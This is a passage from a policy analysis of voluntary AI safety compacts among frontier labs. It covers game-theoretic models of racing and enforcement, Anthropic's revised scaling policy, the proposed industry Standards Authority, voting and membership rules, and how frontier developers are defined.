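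Gan measures the temptation to break a pledge by how much safer a month's delay must make the race before a lab would accept it. Labs acting together would accept the delay if it cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.0025. A lab acting alone would require a cut of 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from each lab counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and the remaining 0.075 from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

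In this model, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the cut that a lone lab demands falls to 0.017, which is still about seven times what the labs would accept together.

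Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. If one lab kept it anyway, its rivals would reduce the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a reduction about 27 per cent as large as a common rule would bring. A pledge to do more safety work would also lose some of its effect, because the labs would race harder. If the share of all computing power devoted to safety rose from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent.

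The pessimism about pledges comes partly from a simplification in Gan's model. Each lab chooses one research share for the whole race, so nobody can respond to a breach after it happens, and the right-hand side of the compliance condition is zero.

### Slow detection and distrust

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that respond to each other. Each firm chooses how fast to develop at every moment, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed rate. Danger appears once the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and races forever after any departure. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard is not too high, joint restraint can last exactly when each firm does at least as well under it as in a permanent race.

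But a race can be self-enforcing under the same conditions. In one of their examples, restraint becomes possible once a measure of the hazard reaches 0.5, but the all-out race remains stable until the measure exceeds 1. At 0.9, either could happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. This is the best case for a compact without penalties, since signing alone might shift those expectations.

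Labs can keep new models to themselves for months, and this delay in detection makes restraint harder. Suppose safety research advances at 60 per cent of a lab's top speed. A lab that races in secret for ten months while its rival keeps to the safe pace gains a lead equal to four months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead when the rival finds out and starts racing too. So slow detection increases *g* as well as postponing the punishment. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if the delay is below a certain limit. They suggest that evaluators working inside the labs, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay.

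Faster detection can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that each firm suspects its rival may be the type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, two firms can agree to stop on the same date, but if each would quickly learn that the other had stopped, each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmation, and if both wait, neither stops. Very fast detection solves this problem by making it worthwhile to stop first. The finding matters more for a one-off halt than for routine testing, where a lab that finds it was the only careful one can change course next quarter.

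### False alarms

The grim trigger works in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because a firm never mistakes a rival's restraint for a breach. Real auditors will sometimes accuse an honest lab. Suppose they do so in 5 per cent of audits and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 20 audits is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Six companies audited once a year each would reach 20 audits in a little over three years. If a single adverse finding ended the compact for everyone, it would probably collapse within three years even if nobody cheated.

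False alarms also weaken deterrence. A lab that expects to lose its place in the compact eventually, however well it behaves, has less to lose by cheating. In the example with δ at 0.9, a 5 per cent false alarm rate reduces the value of the compact's future from 180 to 0.9 × 20/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 124. Cheating now raises the chance of punishment by 55 points, from 5 to 60 per cent, so the expected extra loss is 0.55 × 124, or about 68. The gain from cheating is still 100, so a lab that would keep its pledge without false alarms now breaks it.

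A penalty that a lab can recover from works better. Suppose the compact fines a lab for each adverse finding but lets it stay. A fine of 182 is enough to deter a breach, because the expected fine is 0.55 × 182, or about 100. False alarms would cost an honest lab about 9 per quarter on average, less than the 20 it gains from the compact, so it has reason to stay.

The compact can delay expulsion until a lab has several findings against it. If the compact expels a lab on its third finding, a lab that cheats before every audit has a 99 per cent chance of expulsion within ten audits, compared with about 1 per cent for an honest lab. Repeated audits distinguish cheating labs from honest ones far more reliably than any single audit can. This is the formal case for graduated sanctions, the fifth of Ostrom's design principles.

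Errors may not be independent, which would weaken the argument. A test that misjudges one lab's unusual model will probably misjudge it again, so the third finding would prove little more than the first. The first fine also has to be substantial when the temptation to breach is strong. Ostrom's herders and irrigators could start with a token penalty because a single breach, such as grazing one extra cow, gained very little. And if a single breach could decide the race or cause a catastrophe, there may be no second offence to punish, so the first penalty has to reflect how grave the breach is.

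### Giving labs a choice

The discussion so far assumes that the labs have already joined. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a developer can also refuse. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best move.

The model has a population of 100 developers who compete in pairs over about 100 rounds. In each round a developer can play safe, which costs it something and moves it forward one step, or play unsafe, which is free and moves it forward *s* steps (*s* > 1). The first to finish wins a prize far larger than its income along the way, and developers who tie split the prize. But an unsafe winner loses everything with probability *r*, the risk of disaster.

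Two unsafe developers finish *s* times sooner than two safe ones, so their prize per round is *s*(1 − *r*) times as large on average. Both would do better playing safe if *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. However, an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival, so safe play spreads unaided only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, those limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Developers as a group earn more from unsafe play below the first limit, and they become careful without any rules above the second. Between the two, they face a dilemma like the one in the first table.

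Han and colleagues then let each pair commit to safe play before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, which gives five strategies.

| Strategy | Commits? | How it plays |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe if the rival commits too, otherwise unsafe; punishes a rival who cheats |
| Quiet committer | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
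| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe player | No | Always safe |

Punishing a developer that breaks its pledge slows that developer down, but it also slows the punisher unless an outside institution does the punishing. Developers that decline to make a pledge face no punishment.

With these options, open risk-takers prevail where the risk is low, punishers prevail in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and independent safe players prevail at higher risks. Without any rules, unsafe play would dominate throughout that zone. Han and colleagues also compare the scheme with blanket punishment of all unsafe play. When punishment slows the offender much more than the punisher, the blanket rule suppresses unsafe play even at low risk, where the model counts it as beneficial. When punishment slows both equally, much unsafe play remains in the dilemma zone. Voluntary commitments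 do better on both counts, and a regulator does not have to know the level of risk in advance.

The scheme works because committed developers choose the unsafe strategy against anyone who refuses to commit, so refusing brings no head start. It also depends on the sanction, since developers who signed and then broke their pledge survived in the population when punishment was inefficient. The result therefore supports enforceable pledges but offers little support for pledges with no penalty.

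The model's other assumptions are harder to accept. It assumes that a sanctioner sees every breach, but detecting breaches is most of what a real compact has to arrange. The analysis covers two developers at a time, and in an earlier version the zone in which safety prevails unaided disappeared as the number of competitors grew. Most seriously, the model assumes that a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. With *s* at 1.5, unsafe play is therefore rated as better for society even at a 30 per cent chance of disaster. That may be tolerable for a product that fails and bankrupts its maker, but the warning about over-regulation carries no weight for an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

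### What the condition leaves out

The compliance condition also omits harm to outsiders, which is not part of *g* or *v*. It can be used to predict whether a lab will keep a promise, but not to judge whether the promise is strict enough. Labs could even make a compact easier to enforce by using it to keep prices high, which would raise *v* at their customers' expense. Gan's model and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also leave out harm to the public, although Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took that harm into account.

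Some executives sincerely care about safety. Crawford and Ostrom's delta parameter, the pride or guilt attached to a norm, would add to the right-hand side of the condition whether or not anybody detected the breach. In the first example, where the expected loss was 45, an aversion to cheating worth 55 would be enough to keep the lab honest. But outsiders cannot observe this amount, and it may change when the lab replaces its chief executive.

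Staff can change the calculation too, because employees who would report a breach raise *p* and those who would resign over one add to *S*. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. But employees who own shares also stand to gain from an early launch, so they may encourage their company to break its pledge.

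The condition also treats all labs alike, although a lab that has fallen behind may have little to lose. If the compact is worth only 5 per quarter to such a lab and δ is 0.9, its future benefits from the compact are worth 45. Without a penalty, even certain detection would not deter it from a breach worth 100. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that participants who lagged chose the unsafe option more often.

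Labs are often unsure who is ahead, and telling them may not help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a finding from the first formal model of such races, that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely. This is in tension with Fudenberg and Koh's case for revealing what labs have built internally. An auditor could reconcile the two by inspecting each lab's unreleased models but telling the other members only whether the lab has kept the rules.

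## Who writes, judges and changes the rules

The compliance condition is about whether a lab gains by breaking a fixed rule, but a lab that can rewrite the rule has no need to break it. Whether a lab can do that depends on position rules, which determine who makes the rules, and aggregation rules, which determine how many others must agree.

### Five roles in one company

A compact needs somebody in each of five roles. A rule-maker writes and amends the rules, a member must follow them, a monitor checks what members do, a judge decides whether they have complied, and an enforcer imposes the consequence if they haven't. The same people can hold several roles. Törbel's villagers were both members and rule-makers, but they left the fines to an official.

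A lab's own safety framework leaves nearly all of the five roles with the lab. The table shows who holds them under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Rule-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
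| Member | Anthropic |
| Monitor | Anthropic's staff; an outside firm about once a year, on procedure only; outside reviewers for some risk reports |
| Judge | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Enforcer | Anthropic's management, over its own staff; nobody, over the company |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who proposes amendments, approves releases, interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches. A complaint about the officer must also go to a board member, which addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. Outside reviewers may publish their criticisms but cannot stop a release. Anthropic chooses these reviewers and is required to use them only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged "highly capable".

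The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to being an outside body with power. Anthropic set it up so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose a majority of its directors. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a dangerous model mainly because rivals pose much the same danger anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. But the board only has to consult the Trust to change the policy itself, so if the trustees refused to approve a release, the board could delete the requirement for their approval. The trustees could then replace directors, but probably not before the launch.

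### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly" required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But an escape clause in that version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without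 equivalent protections.

Version 3.0 replaces the general promise with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate the work of a top research team, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans for such a model are ambitious security research, full records of its AI development, systematic tests of the model's behaviour, better attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic aspires to follow the industry recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

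Some duties to delay survive in an appendix, and they depend on what competitors are doing:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as long as it takes to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
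- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying.

None of these requires Anthropic to pause when it is in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case that worries most advocates of a pause.

Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) added three practical difficulties. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, US federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and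 growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report had called the highest of its security standards for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Whether it helps for one lab to hold back depends on how its rivals respond. In Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat, so holding back alone does some good. Anthropic expects careless developers to continue anyway. No leading lab has paused long enough to test either assumption.

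Defenders of the change thought the old promise unwise. A board member preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic blamed heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation in a statement cited in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them have concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Mowshowitz asks why any other lab should make this commitment if Anthropic can't.

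Saying that Anthropic "broke" its promise is too strong if it means that the company trained a model the old policy forbade. By the company's account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and its policy had always allowed for amendments. But the critics have a point about what the promise was worth, because Anthropic's board could release the company from it at any time. Employees who had joined because of the promise had no vote, and neither did the officials and rival labs that Anthropic had hoped to influence with it.

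Many revisions are probably sound, but outsiders have trouble telling which. In May 2025, when Anthropic first had to meet its third safety level, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that this level had to keep out. It explained that the dangers did not depend much on employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but the people who made this judgement would otherwise have had to build the defences. The change log in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more amendments between April and July 2026, bringing the total to nine versions in less than three years.

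The law does little to slow a developer that wants to weaken its own safety commitments. California requires a large developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but allows the change to weaken the framework. Anthropic also meets its legal duties mainly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its voluntary policy requires only that it publish an amendment by the day the amendment takes effect. Requiring six months' notice for any change that loosens a duty would give employees, customers and legislators time to object, and would be little burden to the company unless it wanted to loosen the duty quickly.

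### The Frontier Model Forum

A body that several firms run together could at least prevent one of them from rewriting the rules alone. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It is a non-profit with a small staff, and its member firms fund it and supply its board. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it identifies best practices, supports standards development, advances independent research, and helps industry, governments, academics and civil society share information. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

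The Forum therefore has members and something like a drafting committee, but it cannot inspect a lab, rule that it has broken a pledge, or punish it. It has no authority over xAI, which is not a member. Its members also could not simply agree to slow down together, because competitors who jointly delay their products risk an antitrust suit. The Forum is useful as a trade association for safety research, but it had no way to make Anthropic keep its promise to pause.

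### The plan for a Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis proposed a stronger arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that makes and enforces rules for its members. These members are firms that trade securities for the public, and they pay for FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules, so FINRA cannot loosen those rules on its own as Anthropic's board can.

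The watchdog Hassabis proposed would have independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board, and most of its money would come from industry. It would write the tests and revise them perhaps every quarter. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger required it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to see it operating "before year-end".

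For a few weeks the federal government seemed likely to adopt the idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported in July that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the plan's failure to a lack of support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, also following The Information, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, mentions reports that Zuckerberg advised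 Trump against such a body. These explanations are broadly compatible. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days after his call, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, became public on 24 September, as did the plan to operate without government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's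 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the Authority would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and turn the labs' earlier voluntary pledges into concrete standards of practice. Those standards would supply much of what the Joint Commitment's clause on auditors lacks. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. 李 names other candidates, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but adds that the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

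The most important questions were still open. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or leave testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that does some of it now. Membership was also unsettled, and Stan notes that no one had set out what the Authority could do to a lab that ignored it. By early December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch, charter or chief executive.

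Meanwhile, a second group had started making rules. The Joint Commitment, Zuckerberg's draft, came five days after the news of the Authority's name, and by late October Jay Clayton's task force was shaping relations between the government and the developers, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The signatories are to hire auditors by 31 December, quite possibly before the Authority exists to decide who is qualified.

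Without the federal half of Hassabis's plan, the Authority would be purely private and govern only firms that consent. It would avoid the constitutional question raised when a private body shares in regulation, but it could not impose the plan's second stage, in which no frontier model reaches the American market without passing. American courts let a private body share in regulation as long as a government agency supervises it, and Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper by law professor Kevin Frazier on whether such a body for AI would pass that test.

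### Counting votes

Even among firms that consent, somebody has to decide how many must agree to a new rule. Suppose the six signatories of the Joint Commitment each had one vote on new standards, and a standard needed four votes to pass. If a rule needs *q* of *n* votes, any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it, which here is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would need one more vote to pass a standard, so Meta, Nvidia and xAI together could block anything they proposed.

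Adding four seats for outsiders, such as independent scientists, brings the total to ten. If a proposal then needs seven votes to pass, 10 − 7 + 1 = 4 votes are enough to block it.

| | Six labs, four votes needed | Six labs and four outsiders, seven votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can three labs block a rule? | Yes | No, if everyone else votes for it |
| Can the labs pass a rule alone? | Yes, any four of them | No, not even all six |
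| Can the outsiders block a rule alone? | There are none | Yes, if all four agree |
| Can the outsiders pass a rule alone? | There are none | No, they need three labs |

The outsiders' position is weaker than it looks, because six labs voting together need only one outsider's vote to pass a rule. It therefore matters a great deal who appoints the outsiders and whether they hope to work for a lab afterwards. Attendance would also matter if the charter required 70 per cent of the votes cast instead of seven seats. If two outsiders missed a meeting, the six labs would have six of the eight votes and could pass a rule by themselves.

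A charter could make rules easier to tighten than to loosen, for example by requiring six votes out of ten to tighten a rule and eight to loosen it. The four outsiders and two labs could then raise a standard, while all six labs would need two outsiders to lower one. Under Anthropic's policy, adding and removing a safeguard require the same board vote.

Labs would have reason to object, because two of them could help pass rules that hurt the other four. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The more members that must agree, the less each one risks being bound by a rule that hurts it, but the longer the group takes to decide. A lab that expects to lose most votes may not join.

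Ostrom's aggregation rules also cover what happens when the members cannot agree. Usually the old rule stays in force. That is harmless in most industries, but a list of tests for AI models becomes outdated within months, so a member who prefers weak tests only has to block the new list. A compact could instead let each list expire after a year and bar releases until the members adopt another. A deadlock would then hurt the labs, but four of the outsiders could exploit this and halt every release by refusing to vote for a new list.

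### The Press Complaints Commission

Giving outsiders seats can also fail to help, as happened with Britain's Press Complaints Commission. Newspapers set it up in 1991, after an official review gave them one last chance to regulate themselves before Parliament stepped in. Outsiders held ten of its 17 seats and editors held the other seven, so the outsiders could outvote the editors.

They had it in only one of the five roles, that of judge. A committee of editors wrote the code of practice. Publishers paid for the Commission through a separate industry body, which also appointed the Commission's chair. The Commission could order a newspaper to print an adverse ruling, but it could not fine anyone, demand documents or compel a witness to answer. It mostly waited for complaints and tried to mediate them.

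In January 2007 a court jailed a *News of the World* reporter, Clive Goodman, and a private investigator, Glenn Mulcaire, for intercepting voicemails. The Commission looked into the matter but did not question Andy Coulson, who had just resigned as editor, and relied on assurances from his successor. In July 2009 *The Guardian* reported that the hacking was much more widespread and that the owner of the *News of the World* had paid more than £1 million to settle claims. The Commission looked into it again and announced that November that it had found no evidence that the *News of the World* had materially misled it. It also criticised *The Guardian*'s stories.

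It withdrew that report in July 2011, after news broke that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The owner closed the paper within days, and the government appointed a judge, Lord Justice Leveson, to hold a public inquiry.

Leveson concluded in November 2012 that the Press Complaints Commission handled complaints but had never really been a regulator. He found that it lacked independence and adequate powers, had sided with the press, and had conducted inquiries into hacking that had no credibility. He still recommended self-regulation, but by a body with no serving editors on its board and with powers to investigate and fine. He also recommended that a separate public body check periodically that it met the standard.

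The press commission's weak powers and lack of independence made each other worse. It could not demand documents, so it had to take the newspaper's word, and because it depended on publishers for its money, it had little incentive to question what it was told. Four outsiders on an AI standards body would be in the same position if the labs controlled the body's budget and decided what information the outsiders could see.

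### Insiders as rule-makers

One argument for letting insiders write the rules is that they have the expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says the scarcest resource such a regulator would need is people who can test frontier models properly, and that these people increasingly work in the private sector. Frazier also considers existing government systems unsuited to detecting the risks or judging the labs' precautions. Government control also risks interference, and Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

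People are also more likely to follow rules they helped make. The economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested this in 2010 with a prisoner's dilemma played for money. Their subjects voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperating partner, and a computer sometimes overrode the vote at random. The same fine produced more cooperation when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even after the researchers accounted for differences between people who voted for the fine and people who voted against it. The game was small and played for small stakes, but the result fits what Ostrom saw among herders and irrigators, which is the basis of her third design principle.

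Much of the case against self-regulation comes from finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but does not think they can replace public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares labs that fund their own evaluators to the issuers of securities who paid the agencies that rated them, an arrangement that undermined public trust during the 2008 crisis. At FINRA, governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it, but the article notes a worry that their own conflicts of interest can shift the board's priorities over time.

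Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Gomez has a commercial interest in making this accusation because Cohere competes with those labs, but large firms can usually bear the cost of a complicated standard more easily than small ones. 李 also reports fears within the industry that open-source developers would struggle to take part in setting the rules.

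The argument from consent is weaker for AI than it was for Alpine pastures. Törbel's villagers would have lost their own grazing if they had written a bad rule, but much of the harm from a badly tested model would fall on people outside the labs. Ostrom's principle, read as giving a say to most people the rules affect, supports seats for outsiders at least as much as seats for the firms. The argument from expertise is stronger, but it shows only that the labs' engineers should help draft the tests, which they can do without holding enough votes to weaken those tests.

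Hassabis expects most of the funding to come from industry because testing needs expensive computers and highly paid staff. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that only neutral sources outside the industry fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while the labs pay for testing equipment that all evaluators could share. Writing definitions costs far less than running large models, so a foundation or a modest public grant could probably cover it.

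## Who is bound, who stays out and who can leave

A compact governs only the companies that join and stay, however well it divides its votes. Boundary rules determine which companies those are by setting who qualifies, what a company must give up to join, and what it loses by leaving.

The labs' compacts barely address who is bound, who stays out or who can leave. In effect, a company qualified for the Joint Commitment by having someone at the White House lunch. It only had to sign to join, and press accounts of the text include no procedure for leaving. The Seoul commitments were no stricter. Inflection signed them in May 2024, two months after Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and Inflection had turned to adapting models for businesses. Nobody was responsible for checking whether signatories still built frontier models.

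### Defining a frontier developer

Legislators and drafters have tried four ways of deciding which developers count.

| Test | Where it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act (10²⁵ operations); California (10²⁶) | Better methods give the same capability for less compute |
| Measured capability | White House commitments, 2023; US review framework, August 2026 | Tests can miss what a model can do |
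| Revenue | California, for its heavier duties ($500 million a year) | A dangerous lab may sell very little |
| Self-selection | Seoul, Joint Commitment, Paris Call | A careless lab can simply stay out |

A compute threshold is the easiest of these to apply, because a developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts. But it goes out of date quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in a year with about 7 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold. A lab can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one and gain much of the stronger model's capability without using as much compute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the second International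 AI Safety Report that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. California counts the compute used in later rounds of training toward its threshold, but not the compute used to run the model.

Capability is closer to what people worry about, but harder to define. The first White House commitments covered only models stronger than "the current industry frontier", which Fist (2023) took to mean GPT-4. If "current" means current at the time of release, a lab that always stays slightly behind the leader is never covered. For the companies that joined in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. A firm far from the frontier therefore had to test each new flagship, while a firm with a very strong model could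 release another equally strong one without testing it.

The American review framework of August 2026 also uses a capability threshold, but the threshold is secret. Developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. A secret threshold is hard to game, but small labs can't tell whether it applies to them, and outsiders can't tell whether a large lab has evaded it.

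Revenue is simple to audit, and California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company cannot avoid the rules by moving its lab into a small subsidiary. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for safety work, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A lab funded by investors might build a frontier model before it sells anything.

A compact could combine a compute threshold with capability tests. Any developer that trains a model with more than a modest amount of compute would have to run a standard set of tests on it, and the results would determine whether the developer owes the full duties. The threshold could be low because crossing it would, by itself, require only testing.

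### Who signed what

The table shows which of seven companies joined each of the four main compacts.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
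| Mistral (France) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI joined all four. But companies that don't sign don't always do less. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluate new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). That is arguably a bigger concession than anything in the Joint Commitment, which Microsoft did not sign.

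Most Chinese developers have not signed these agreements. Zhipu signed at Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI followed in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), they promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix vulnerabilities promptly. A revised version in July 2025 added a pledge to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

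These promises resemble the White House commitments of 2023 more than the Seoul ones, because they call for tests but don't set a level of risk at which a company must stop. In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework that sets such levels, called red lines, but adopting it is optional. Chinese developers also work under binding rules. Providers of many public-facing models must register them and pass a security assessment, though Zhang and colleagues note that the rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results, so an American lab would have little evidence of whether its Chinese rivals were being careful.

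### Meta and the open-weight developers

The most important US holdout from the planned Standards Authority is Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the idea. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large developers. Meta rejects review before release because it says a delay of even a month could make the United States lose its lead. It would rather have labs give the government models that are still in training, along with staff to help examine them. Meta's statement does not mention external audits, although the accord that Zuckerberg drafted calls for them.

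The Authority's founders also disagree with one another. Anthropic wants a government agency with the power to block a dangerous release. Google wants developers to certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing centre but, as Pielemeier and colleagues note, does not address whether the centre could halt a release. A compact broad enough to include Meta would probably have to give up mandatory review before release. A stricter one would leave Meta, a very rich competitor, free to launch whenever it liked, which would make every member more tempted to defect.

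Many safety duties work only if a company runs its model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse or switch the model off. Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, can do neither once the weights are public. A compact written around such duties therefore either leaves these developers out or requires something they cannot do. The August framework appears to have left them out. Nolan points out that this exempts the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Testing before release would be a fairer common duty, since open-weight and closed developers both still control their models at that point.

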